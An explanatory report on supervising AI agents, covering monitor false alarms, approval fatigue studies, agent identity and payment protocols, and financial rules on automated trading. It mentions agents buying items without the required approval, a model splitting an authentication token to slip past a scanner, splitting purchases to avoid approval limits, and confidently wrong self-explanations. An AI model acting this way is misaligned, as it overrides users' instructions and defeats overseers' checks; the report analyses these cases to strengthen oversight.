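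Anthropic avoids most human review by sending a blocked action back to the agent instead of to a person, so a false alarm only means one more attempt. If each harmless action has a 0.4% chance of being blocked, independently of the others, a session of 200 harmless actions has a 55% chance of at least one block. A system that halted at every block would therefore stop more than half of such sessions unnecessarily. The method suits coding, where an agent can often reach the same result by a safer route. It suits purchases less well, because there may be no other way to buy the item, and the agent would then have to ask the customer.

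The share of actions that are harmful matters as much as the quality of the monitor. If 1 in 100 actions were harmful instead of 1 in 10,000, about 48% of alerts from the monitor with a 1% false-positive rate would be correct. Nobody knows the true share for agents that shop or send mail, and it surely differs by type of action. A company that concentrates its monitoring on the types most likely to cause harm will get more real alerts per hour of review.

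### How far does an agent get before it stops?

When a monitor holds an action before it runs, and judges it correctly, nothing gets through. When the monitor raises an alert afterwards, the agent continues until somebody stops it, and

actions that pass = actions per hour × (hours to detect + hours to respond)

The intruders at Hugging Face performed about 17,600 recorded actions in roughly two and a half days, an average of about 290 an hour. OpenAI's staff now have 30 minutes to show that a severe alert is false, which at that pace would allow about 145 more actions. On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the decisive alert and the first attempts to stop the runs, which would allow about 1,600. A company that reads its logs once a day could be 7,000 actions behind.

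Under the formula, faster detection is of limited use if the response is slow. OpenAI said in August that it was putting significantly more computing power into monitoring chains of thought so that it could intervene sooner. But on 19 July the alert had already come, and the delay was in the time people took to understand it and act. A company can shorten that delay by letting the monitor pause the agent first and having a person decide afterwards, as OpenAI's trajectory monitor does. False alarms then interrupt work, so the decision also depends on the false-positive rate.

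Counting actions is most useful when harm builds up gradually, as when an intruder works through a network. But a single payment or message can do all its harm at once. Monitoring afterward can at best prevent another, and the only supervision that can prevent the first is a check before it goes out.

### What people do when an agent asks them

The user is best placed to know what she wanted, because she can remember things she never typed, such as not having $30,000 to spend on a speaking slot. But human approval causes the longest and least predictable delay, since the agent has to wait until somebody looks at the screen. It also depends on people paying attention, and the evidence suggests they mostly don't.

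*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025. All of them used coding agents at work at least weekly, 12 of them daily. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, asked the developers what they did before, during and after an agent's work, without supplying a definition of oversight. They found four kinds of activity: setting limits in advance, planning the task with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result.

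The developers rarely watched their agents work. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning on their own initiative, and those who did only glanced at it. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a task taking unusually long. The researchers suspect that the developers watched so little partly because they had cut their work into small tasks, which the agents finished quickly and which were easy to check at the end. Watching was also of limited use. One developer found that the agent's explanations of its own behaviour were always confident but wrong about a tenth of the time. Another found that an agent did not get back on track when redirected, so the only remedy was to stop it and start again with a better prompt.

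The developers talked most about reviewing finished work. One read and approved every line of code for serious projects. Others relied on shortcuts, such as treating code that passed its tests as correct, or let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, so the study can't show how common these habits are. The findings are still discouraging because these were experts in well-resourced companies, with a professional interest in getting the result right, and Dhanorkar and colleagues expect other users to have more difficulty.

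Checking an agent's work at the end makes sense for code, because a developer can inspect the code before using it. It works badly for an agent that acts on other companies' services, because by the end the order has gone through and the email has arrived.

Approval prompts are meant to get people to review an agent's action before it happens. Anthropic's first article on auto mode reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of them, and its August article puts the figure at 97%. An attentive person would also approve almost everything if only one action in 10,000 were harmful, so these rates don't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, which is better evidence about how attentive they are. A plan arrives once, in ordinary language, when the user is thinking about the task.

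In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who knew they were in a coding study but not what it was measuring. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved, and let through 6 that testers had refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts.

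Anthropic published these results in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and someone guarding a real company's data might do better. The artificial setting less easily explains the decline over a session, because it was the same for early and late prompts. The decline fits what security researchers call approval fatigue.

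*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents causing problems with people's files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the action would do. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but a user who approves it approves every command in the script.

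Experienced users give agents more freedom but also interrupt them more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises an Anthropic study from February 2026. New users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with roughly 750 sessions behind them. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from about 5% to 9%. The experienced users may have stopped approving each step and instead stepped in when something looked wrong. That is a reasonable way to supervise work that can be undone, provided that they are watching.

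Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that people can intervene only if they understand that something needs doing and have the control to do it. Otherwise, a company may make them responsible for preventing harm they cannot prevent, which creates an illusion of human control. A user who clicks through her fiftieth opaque prompt of the day is in roughly that position. She will be on record as having approved the action, and she may have to answer for it.

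### Saving approval for what can't be undone

One remedy is to ask the user for approval less often, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several ways of doing so. Letting an agent act freely inside a sandbox reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84%, by Anthropic's count, but a sandbox protects the user only if someone has set it up correctly. It also does little for an agent that works entirely outside it, on a shop's website or in a mailbox. Some products ask the user to approve a plan instead of each step, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people do read plans. But an agent can depart from its plan, so its actions still need to be checked.

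How often users should check an agent's work depends partly on what they lose when something goes wrong. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), participants dealt with an agent's errors by going through its work from the beginning to find the mistake, correcting it and having the agent redo the rest. They wanted some checkpoints along the way so that they would have less to redo, but not at every step. One said of checking each step, "I'd rather do it myself." Participants were content with fewer checks when the agent was more accurate. These preferences assume that the work can be redone, and when it can't, even a fairly accurate agent should stop and ask.

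Monitoring only the riskier kinds of action also reduces false alarms. Suppose that, of the hypothetical million actions a day, 10,000 are payments, deletions or messages to new recipients, and that these include 80 of the 100 harmful ones. A monitor that examines only those 10,000, and still catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, catches 72 harmful actions and raises 99 false alarms. About 42% of its alerts are real, and reading them takes less than nine hours a day instead of 504. It misses 18 harmful actions that a monitor covering everything would have caught.

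The company could also send all 10,000 of these actions to the account holders for approval. If 10,000 customers share the million actions equally, each would see one prompt a day on average, compared with a hundred if the company asked about every action. A hundred is well past the point at which Anthropic's testers stopped noticing danger.

Someone has to choose which actions need approval, and any list will have gaps. Robb's address went out in an ordinary message to a buyer, which costs nothing to send and looks like hundreds of others. An agent could also make ten small purchases without triggering the prompt that one large purchase would. A fixed list therefore works best with a second model that can add actions to it. The software that carries out an action should also hold it for approval. OpenAI instead relied on Operator to ask before buying, and Operator bought the eggs without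 asking.

Anthropic has moved some way towards this arrangement. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that, by 12 November, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every Claude Code plan, while a configuration for work under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still started with manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. In late October, it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps for Pro, Max and Team subscribers. The safety figures it published with that announcement covered only Claude Code, so they don't measure how often the judge will be wrong about an email or a purchase.

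## Who is able to see and stop an agent's action?

A monitor can judge only the information it receives. Anthropic can check Claude Code's actions because it runs the model and wrote the software around it, so the user's messages and the agent's tool calls both go through its systems. Many other agents involve more companies. Suppose the shirt customer had used a start-up's shopping assistant. The start-up pays a large developer to use its model and has delegated access to her account at the shop. The table shows what each party could see of the purchase and what it could do about it.

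| | Developer | Deployer (the start-up) | Account holder | Third-party service (the shop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Sees the version the start-up passes on | Sees it | Wrote it | Does not see it |
| Agent's reasoning | Sees all of it | Sees what the developer sends back | Sees what the start-up displays | Does not see it |
| Tool call | Sees the call as the model wrote it | Sees the call and whether it went out | Sees what the start-up displays | Sees the request that arrives |
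| Effect on the account | Infers it from the shop's reply, if the start-up passes that on | Infers it from the shop's reply | Sees it when she looks | Sees it at once |
| Power to stop the action | Can refuse to answer, or cut off the start-up | Can hold the call | Can refuse a prompt or withdraw access | Can reject the request |
| Power to reverse it | None | Can request a cancellation, if its access allows | Can cancel, return or dispute | Can cancel and refund |

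The developer can see the model's tool calls and the shop's replies, because both pass through its computers as text. But it can't tell whether the start-up edited the customer's words or whether it actually sent the calls, and it may not know who the customer is. If the developer suspects trouble, it can stop answering, which may leave a task half done, or close the start-up's account, which also halts the agents of all the start-up's other customers.

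The shop, by contrast, could undo the order in a minute, but it has no reason to, because it never learned of the instruction not to buy. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that whoever runs an agent can generally see all of its output, whereas an outside service sees only the part that concerns that service.

Shops may also dislike making reversal easy. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that online merchants would struggle to predict demand if customers kept undoing their agents' orders. Easy reversal could also make developers and users careless, since whoever reverses the actions would bear the consequences of their mistakes. The paper suggests insurance as one remedy, with a premium or deductible so that users still have some money at stake.

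### It depends on who runs the model

A developer can see and stop the most when it also runs the agent, as OpenAI did with Operator. It then has the deployer's view as well as its own and can hold an action before it is sent. It still doesn't see everything. Operator deliberately kept no record while Fowler typed his passwords, and a developer sees a customer's card statement only if the agent opens it. Meta also had the service's view, because it owns the marketplace where Muse handled Robb's listings.

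The start-up in the example reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets its software send text to the model and receive replies. Business customers often want the provider to promise not to keep that text. Chan, Ezell and colleagues cite such offers from 2023 and 2024, though Google's "no-logging" version still kept logs for 72 hours. Microsoft also let some customers turn off its safety filters. These terms may have changed since.

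A developer that promises not to store any session data can still monitor an agent as it works. A chat service can delete an abusive message as soon as someone sends it without storing the conversation, and a developer can check a tool call in the same way. Agent software usually resends the session so far with each request, so the developer could also check the whole sequence while the text is in memory. But it could not review the session after a complaint, or notice that harmless-looking requests on two different days were parts of the same harmful task. If OpenAI had run its July tests on these terms, investigators would have had no transcripts to read.

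When a deployer builds the agent, the deployer holds most of the controls. It stores the access token, sets the permissions and decides which calls wait for approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends a similar division of work. Whoever writes the agent's software should limit its permissions to the current task, the deployer should decide which actions need fresh authorisation, and the cloud company should supply a closed-off environment for the agent to run in. This is sensible, but it leaves much of the work to companies that may be small and new. A deployer can also split one task among models from several developers, so that no developer sees enough of the agent's actions to judge the sequence.

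Companies that can give users control over agents don't always want to. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that AI companies may hesitate to let people restrict activities that earn the company money, such as making purchases or viewing advertisements.

The developer of an open model can have no view of how it is used. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own machine. The developer then receives none of the agent's instructions or tool calls and won't know that the agent exists. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, no intermediary can monitor an agent that runs locally. The developer can train in safeguards before release, but users can remove them. These models are also capable, since Casper and colleagues put them 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

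An open-source agent does not always use an open model. AutoGPT is free software that a user can run at home, but in an example from Chan, Ezell and colleagues, it sends its requests to OpenAI's GPT-4, so OpenAI sees the text of every step. If the agent used an open model running on the same computer, nobody outside would see any of that text until a request reached a shop or a bank.

A developer cannot supervise a model when somebody else runs it and sends nothing back to the developer. This applies to a hobbyist running an open model on a laptop, and also to a company hosting one for thousands of customers, where only the company can supervise. The developer of a closed model may also be unable to see what it does on another firm's servers, unless their contract provides for access.

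### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Chan, Ezell and colleagues proposed three measures for making agents more visible, and much of the later work builds on these measures. They use "deployer" in a broader sense than usual, for any company that runs an agent or its underlying model for users, including a developer that sells access to its model. They focused on deployers because information about agents' activity already passes through these companies' systems.

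An agent identifier shows the other parties to an interaction that an AI agent is involved, and possibly which one. For example, a request to a shop's software could include the identifier in its header, the part of a web request that describes the sender. Designers have to choose which actions carry the identifier and who can read it. They can also attach an "agent card" with background information, such as safety test results, the agent's tools and goals, and the user and companies behind it. If an agent ran a financial scam, a regulator could use the identifier on its payments to find the card, then ask the company running the agent to shut it down.

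With an identifier, the shop would have known that software was placing the shirt order. A card listing the customer's goals might even have included the words "do not buy". But a shop that could read every customer's goals would learn a great deal about them, and most customers probably wouldn't want that.

Real-time monitoring, in the paper's sense, can be done by the company running the agent, the outside service, or both. It suits clear rules such as a spending cap, because the monitor has to decide immediately. Agent identifiers would make it more powerful. One agent moving money quickly may be harmless, but a great many doing the same thing could overload a system or crash prices. A monitor can detect this only if it can tell which requests come from agents.

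Activity logs cover what real-time monitoring misses. The company running the agent is better placed to record how a tool changed the agent's behaviour, while the service is better placed to record what the tool did. Some harms are discovered only long afterwards, such as years of bias by an agent that hires staff, so logs may have to be kept after the agent is retired.

Keeping records for a long time raises privacy concerns. If an agent handles much of someone's life, its records are in effect records about that person, and agents are easier to watch than people because much of their activity runs through a few companies. Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest collecting less where the risk is lower, and limiting both the detail and the number of records that each party can see. A regulator who wants to know how many agents are shopping online needs only totals, while an investigator with a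 compelling reason might see one named customer's log. The paper offers these measures as options for further study and does not call for their immediate adoption.

### Agents that nobody hosts

None of these measures works by default when users run their own agents, because the users would have to attach the identifiers and keep the logs themselves. Someone planning a fraud is unlikely to do this. Chan, Ezell and colleagues therefore look for other companies that a user-run agent cannot avoid.

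Cloud companies can notice when a customer uses a lot of computing power, and could ask whether the customer is running agents and what safeguards it has. This might catch an operation with thousands of agents, but it would miss a single agent buying a shirt. One shopping agent uses too little computing power to stand out, and if it runs on a home computer, it uses none from a cloud company.

Outside services are more promising, because an agent buying something has to deal with a shop. A service could turn away agents that lack an identifier. Chan's summary of *Visibility into AI Agents* gives the example of a bank that demands a digital signature identifying the agent. An agent could get around this by using the ordinary web page as a person would. Services could then ask for proof of human identity before risky actions, but a capable agent might forge the documents or steal real ones.

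These methods could also do harm. A few companies dominate cloud computing, and Chan, Ezell and colleagues compare monitoring all of those companies' users to monitoring much of society. If useful services accepted only agents from approved companies, people could be stuck with agents that record too much or work badly in their language. Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest limiting any requirement to the riskiest services and making identifiers free and easy to get. Their model is Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically gives websites free security certificates.

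*Infrastructure for AI Agents* also suggests that a shop or another agent could file an incident report when it has trouble with a locally run agent. Such reports would help show what these agents do in general. If the agent was anonymous, though, the report might give investigators no leads.

### From proposals to signed requests

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* also explains why the access tokens described earlier can't serve as identifiers. Each token works at only one service, so it can't show that the agent causing trouble at a shop is the one that caused trouble at a bank the day before. It also can't connect an agent to the helpers it creates for parts of a task. The paper proposes an ID for each running copy of an agent, along with "identity binding", which links the agent to a person or company that can answer for it. The link need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold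 the name and release it when someone has grounds to ask, as a vehicle registry does for the owner of a number plate.

An ID could also carry certificates about the agent's safety, though these are only as reliable as the organisation that issues them. The paper cites TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Edelman found in 2009 that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without it.

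Companies have since built parts of this. According to Casper and colleagues, ChatGPT's agent now signs every web request it sends. The sender computes the signature with a secret key, and the receiving site can check it without knowing that key. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, verifies agents' requests in a similar way, using keys that the agents' operators publish. Google Cloud ties an agent's credentials to the computing environment where it runs, so a thief cannot use them elsewhere. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools, lets an agent carry proof of whom it is acting for and within what limits.

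A signature on a web request shows where the request came from, so a shop can be confident that it is dealing with ChatGPT's agent and not an impostor. The signature doesn't establish that the customer wanted the purchase. An unsigned request could come from a person or an agent, since people's browsers don't sign their requests either.

In October, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a set of ten principles with a wider scope than its February draft. The principles cover consumers' agents as well as those inside companies, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, every agent should have its own identity, distinct from its user's but traceable to whoever launched it. The agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should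 not be able to alter the record of its actions.

Another principle that applies directly to the shirt example is that a system should keep what an agent is permitted to do separate from what it decides to try. A fixed permission rule against checkout would have kept the two separate. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't satisfy all ten principles. It plans demonstrations for businesses and consumers, followed by a practical guide.

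### A signed record of what the customer allowed

Payment protocols for agents try to give the shop the piece of information that it lacks in the table, namely what the customer permitted. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, creates records of the limits she approved and of the information each participant received. Luitel describes a fuller system of this kind, parts of which AP2 already provides, and applies it to the shirt:

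1. The agent company turns the customer's request into limits that other companies' software can check: search for 15 minutes, buy nothing, and pass no purchasing power to another agent. She sees this version and approves it, and the company keeps her original words.
2. The company creates an authorisation record that links her account, the agent and the task, and signs it. The shop and the payment service can then verify who issued the record and whether anyone has changed it.
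3. A random task reference travels with every request and appears in every company's records. It contains no name or account number and gives the agent no authority. It only allows someone to match the records later.
4. At checkout, the shop verifies the signature and compares the purchase with the limits. It finds that buying is forbidden and refuses the order, even though the agent's standing access to her account includes checkout.
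5. The shop records the rule, the decision and the time, in a form that reveals later changes. The customer receives a plain-language receipt explaining that the agent tried to buy the shirt and that the shop blocked it.

This would have fixed the problem in the original example. The company taking the order receives the restriction, and the check does not depend on the agent behaving well. Investigators could later match the charge to the task without guessing.

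In Luitel's design, however, the agent company signs the record, so the signature shows the shop only what the company claims the customer approved. If the company's software turned "do not buy" into "buy for less than $30", the signature would still be valid. The customer is meant to catch that error when she approves the limits, but that is one more approval prompt, and Anthropic's testers let most dangerous commands through such prompts. The record identifies only the account, so a thief who had taken it over could approve the limits himself. It also can't show that the agent chose well within the limits, since an ugly green shirt for $28 would pass every check.

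AP2 also does not determine who bears the loss in a dispute, how long each company must keep its evidence, or how anyone can retrieve it. Legislation may not fill these gaps soon. The AI AGENT Act, which Warner introduced in July 2026, would have NIST identify or develop standards for verifying a user's authorisation, but Luitel notes that it would not expressly require a chain of evidence across companies.

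The system also works only for agents that take part in it. An agent running on the customer's computer could open the shop's ordinary page, log in with her password and pay with her saved card, without presenting a signed record. Refusing every order that lacked one would turn away people shopping for themselves, but accepting those orders would let an agent buy the shirt even if it had instructions not to.

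## What supervision must financial firms give the agents they use?

A bank that uses an agent in its own business avoids many of the difficulties of the shirt purchase. The bank writes the instructions, sets the agent's permissions and often runs the system the agent acts on, so it holds most of the evidence and most of the power to stop a mistake. Its regulators are also unusually well prepared, because they have long required brokers to supervise their salespeople and have had strict rules for trading software for more than a decade.

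Financial firms already use agents widely, but mostly in modest roles. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises a survey published in October 2026 by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's conduct regulator for financial firms. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. In another survey, cited in TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026), 52% of respondents in finance said they were actively using agents, but more than half of those were still running pilots.

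Regulators have published a good deal about these agents, but only part of it is binding. They can punish a firm for breaking a binding rule even if no customer lost money. In guidance, regulators explain what they think is sensible, and a firm that ignores it may face only difficult questions. Nearly all of the rules and guidance concern the financial firm, not the company that developed the model.

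### A rule written for salespeople

FINRA, an industry body overseen by the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), writes and enforces rules for American brokers. FINRA Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to keep its business and staff in compliance with securities law and FINRA's rules. The firm must put its procedures in writing, enforce them, and assign each registered employee to a supervisor. A principal, meaning a manager qualified to supervise, must review the firm's securities transactions and document the review in writing. The procedures must also cover how the firm reviews emails and other correspondence, although it can focus on the riskier items instead of reading everything.

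The words "reasonably designed" set a standard for the system as a whole, so a firm that had sensible procedures and enforced them has not necessarily broken the rule when an employee cheats a customer. But a firm does break the rule if it has no procedures for part of its business, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

Suppose a broker lets an agent answer customers' emails and enter the trades they request. The rule's provisions on staff apply to "associated persons", which for this purpose means human beings, so the broker doesn't have to register the agent or assign it a supervisor. But the broker still has to supervise the business the agent conducts. The agent's trades are the firm's trades, and a principal has to review them. The rule sets no general deadline for that review. Reading the previous day's trades each morning may be adequate for a salesperson who makes thirty trades a day,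 but an agent could make thousands before the next morning's review.

In *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, FINRA warns that agents may act beyond "the user's actual or intended scope and authority". This wording covers Robb's case even if his agent stayed within its permission settings, as it arguably did, because it did things he never intended. FINRA also warns that agents may act without human approval, and that long chains of reasoning can make a result hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to put a person in the process, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions and decisions.

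For generative AI in general, the chapter suggests storing logs of prompts and outputs and recording which version of a model the firm used, and when. An update can suddenly change an agent's behaviour, and an investigator who doesn't know which version was running may be unable to reproduce the mistake.

FINRA followed the chapter with *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a short note by Ruppert, one of its executives. It describes six types of agent that brokers are beginning to explore, from software that talks to customers to agents that devise and carry out trading strategies. The note repeats the chapter's warnings about scope and human approval, and states that it creates no new requirements or interpretations of existing ones. The chapter has no such disclaimer, but it says that existing rules continue to apply and presents its points about agents as things firms "may wish to consider".

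A broker that never tracked its agent's actions would therefore not have broken any rule in the chapter or the note, but it might well have broken Rule 3110. After an incident, FINRA could argue that a reasonable firm would have considered a risk that its regulator had publicly described.

Some of the agents on Ruppert's list do supervisory work, monitoring trading for signs of market manipulation or money laundering. FINRA suggests that firms relying on generative AI in their supervisory systems consider the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy. It doesn't give an acceptable rate of misses or false positives, so each firm has to decide how many bad trades it will tolerate missing and how many false alarms its staff can review.

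### Limits that every order has to pass

The rules for automated trading are more specific, because software can place orders much faster than anyone can review them. SEC Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, dates from 2010. It applies to brokers that send orders directly to an exchange or similar market, or let customers do so through the broker's connection. Before an order goes out, the broker's controls must be able to block it if

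- it would take the customer or the broker past a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- its price or size falls outside set limits, or it looks like a duplicate; or
- it would break a legal requirement that applies before an order is entered, such as a ban on trading a particular share.

The broker's surveillance staff must also receive immediate reports of completed trades. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

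These limits are fixed permission rules like those described earlier. They work the same way whether a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent produced the order, because the software examines only the order. For the same reason, they can't detect a trade that the customer didn't want. If a customer asks an agent to sell half her shares in a company and it sells all of them, the order will probably pass. But a capital limit can catch an agent that splits a large purchase into hundreds of small ones, which checks on single actions miss, because the small orders together use up as much of the limit as one large order would.

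The rule also requires the broker to keep the limits under its own direct and exclusive control, with a narrow exception for some checks that another broker performs. The broker can buy the software from a vendor, but it can't let the vendor or the customer control the settings. Safeguards that a developer trains into a model, however good, would not satisfy this requirement by themselves.

The European Union goes further on how people must monitor trading. Its Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has applied since January 2018 to investment firms that use algorithmic trading, in which a computer decides matters such as whether, when or at what price to place an order, with little or no human involvement. An AI agent that made these decisions for an investment firm would fall within the definition. The regulation requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders, and on the number of messages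 a firm sends to a market.

Under Article 16, the firm must also monitor all of its algorithmic trading in real time whenever it is sending orders. Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and risk-control staff who do not report to that trader must do this monitoring. The monitoring system must produce alerts within five seconds of the event that caused them. The firm needs a process for acting on an alert as soon as possible, if necessary by withdrawing from the market in an orderly way.

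Article 12 requires the firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on any or all of the markets to which it is connected. The regulation's term for this is "kill functionality". Compliance staff must either have access to it or be in direct contact at all times with someone who does.

This is active supervision in the full sense. The independent second watcher is a sensible precaution because a trader whose algorithm starts behaving strangely has money and pride invested in believing it works, just as people running a test may be reluctant to halt it. As far as the published accounts show, nobody outside the project was responsible for challenging the OpenAI on-call staff's decision to let the ExploitGym run continue on 27 June.

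The European rule requires an alert within five seconds but sets no deadline for the human response. The kill function cancels only unfilled orders, so it stops further trades, but the firm still owns whatever it has already bought.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The large American broker Knight Capital nearly put itself out of business on the morning of 1 August 2012. The SEC described the events in an October 2013 order, its first enforcement case under the market access rule. No AI was involved, but the case is a useful test of supervision because Knight had several of the right controls and had not connected them.

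Knight had written code to take part in a programme for small investors' orders that the New York Stock Exchange was about to start. The code reused a flag, a marker attached to an order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. In the days before the launch, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. Nobody else checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to do so.

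When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg. That function was supposed to stop sending orders to the market once it had filled the customer's order. But years earlier Knight had moved the code that counted how much had been filled, without testing whether Power Peg still worked, so the server kept sending orders.

While processing 212 customer orders, the server sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes and completed more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stock it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion that it had not meant to sell. Getting out of these positions cost the firm more than $460 million.

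Between about 8 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, one of Knight's internal systems sent a group of staff 97 automated emails that named the order-routing system and reported the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. As with the early messages on the OpenAI agents' board, the evidence existed before the harm, but in both cases nobody was responsible for reading it.

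Once trading began, Knight's staff could see that something was wrong but didn't know what. The firm had no written procedure for such an emergency, so its technicians searched for the fault while the system was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made matters worse because those servers then started running Power Peg as well.

Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted trades, which could have contained the damage if Knight had linked it to a control that could block orders. By the end, the positions were worth more than 3,000 times that amount. Staff could see the firm's positions on a screen, but it raised no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

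Knight completed about 1,500 trades a second on average. Under the European timings, an alert after five seconds would have come after about 7,400 trades. If someone had then taken one minute to cancel everything, about 89,000 more would have gone through, only about 2% of the actual total. A working $2 million limit would have stopped the orders without anyone having to understand them first.

The SEC found that Knight had violated the market access rule, which was already in force, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty was far smaller than the trading loss. Knight bore that loss itself, so it had a strong financial reason to supervise its software properly, and it still did not. A company whose agent loses other people's money has a weaker incentive to supervise it.

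Unlike Knight's faulty software, which had no goal, an AI agent might try to get around a control, as OpenAI's model did when it split an authentication token to get past a scanner. A limit on orders is harder to evade, because every order has to go through the broker's connection to the market. This is true only if the agent can't change the limit or reach the market through another connection, so a broker that lets an agent maintain its trading software should deny the agent access to the code and settings that hold the limits.

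### When does an agent have to ask?

Most of a bank's agents will do work other than trading shares. They may answer complaints, pay invoices, or decide whether to release a payment the bank has frozen on suspicion of fraud. This work has no equivalent of the five-second alert, and regulators have relied on guidance instead.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the major economies. In June 2026 it published draft practices for all types of financial institution that use AI. TechCentral reported that the non-binding draft called for limits on what agents could do and for human approval of high-risk actions, such as financial transactions above certain thresholds. The FSB was worried that agents might depart from a firm's intentions without staff noticing or being able to step in quickly.

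The final version came out on 15 October, after the Hugging Face break-in, and is firmer about agents. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB now considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses. It wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval. The Greek outlet Infocom reports that the intensity of oversight should depend on how important and risky the use is, and on how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is. This guidance on oversight is part of a set of 12 practices. Four concern firm-wide governance, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), and the other eight cover managing AI risks from a system's inception to its retirement.

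A firm that follows this advice has to choose its own triggers, and the trading rules suggest how. A bank that requires approval for any payment over $10,000 could also limit the daily total, as the market access rule does for a broker's capital, so that an agent can't avoid approval by splitting a large payment into smaller ones. The payment software should apply both limits, so that approval doesn't depend on the agent asking for it, which was the case with Operator. The triggers also need to be rare enough to avoid approval fatigue.

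Banks and brokers had lobbied against anything more exact. In its July response to the draft, the Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body, asked the FSB to keep its approach proportionate and based on principles, and particularly not to let the practices and case studies become prescriptive (GFMA, 2026). This objection has some merit, since a five-second deadline would be pointless for an agent that drafts letters. But it is much weaker for agents that move money, because their actions can be counted, their limits can be stated in figures, and a regulator can check whether a bank enforced those limits.

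The FCA took a similar approach in its 19 October paper on good and poor practice. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA proposed no new rules and expects firms to apply the existing ones to AI. Those rules include the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to customers, and they make senior managers personally accountable for the areas they run.

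The FCA's examples of good practice include ongoing monitoring, trained oversight staff, clear routes for escalating problems, and human oversight that is more than a formality. It also found that some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who would govern them, which left staff with no clear way to raise risks when they emerged. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* adds that some firms hadn't adapted their monitoring as their systems changed.

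Incident reporting is one part of the FCA's plans that may become a firmer duty. Legal 500 reports that the regulator will extend its existing rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near-misses. Firms can report a near-miss, such as a wrong payment that someone stopped in time, only if they monitor closely enough to notice it. The requirement would therefore put some indirect pressure on firms that keep logs without reading them.

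American bank regulators have moved more slowly. In April 2026 they updated their guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank will rely on a faulty model, but left out generative AI and agents. They also said they would not criticise a bank for failing to comply with the guidance, as Quartz (2026) reported. In November one of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for the examiners who inspect national banks. Its title is the federal government's new name for AI.

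The OCC tells examiners to focus more on what would happen if an agent failed or somebody misused it than on how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The OCC's framework sorts uses into four illustrative tiers, and examiners may also consider whether the bank could reverse an action, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). An agent that releases frozen payments would rank as high-risk even if the technology were simple, because a fraudster can move the money on within minutes.

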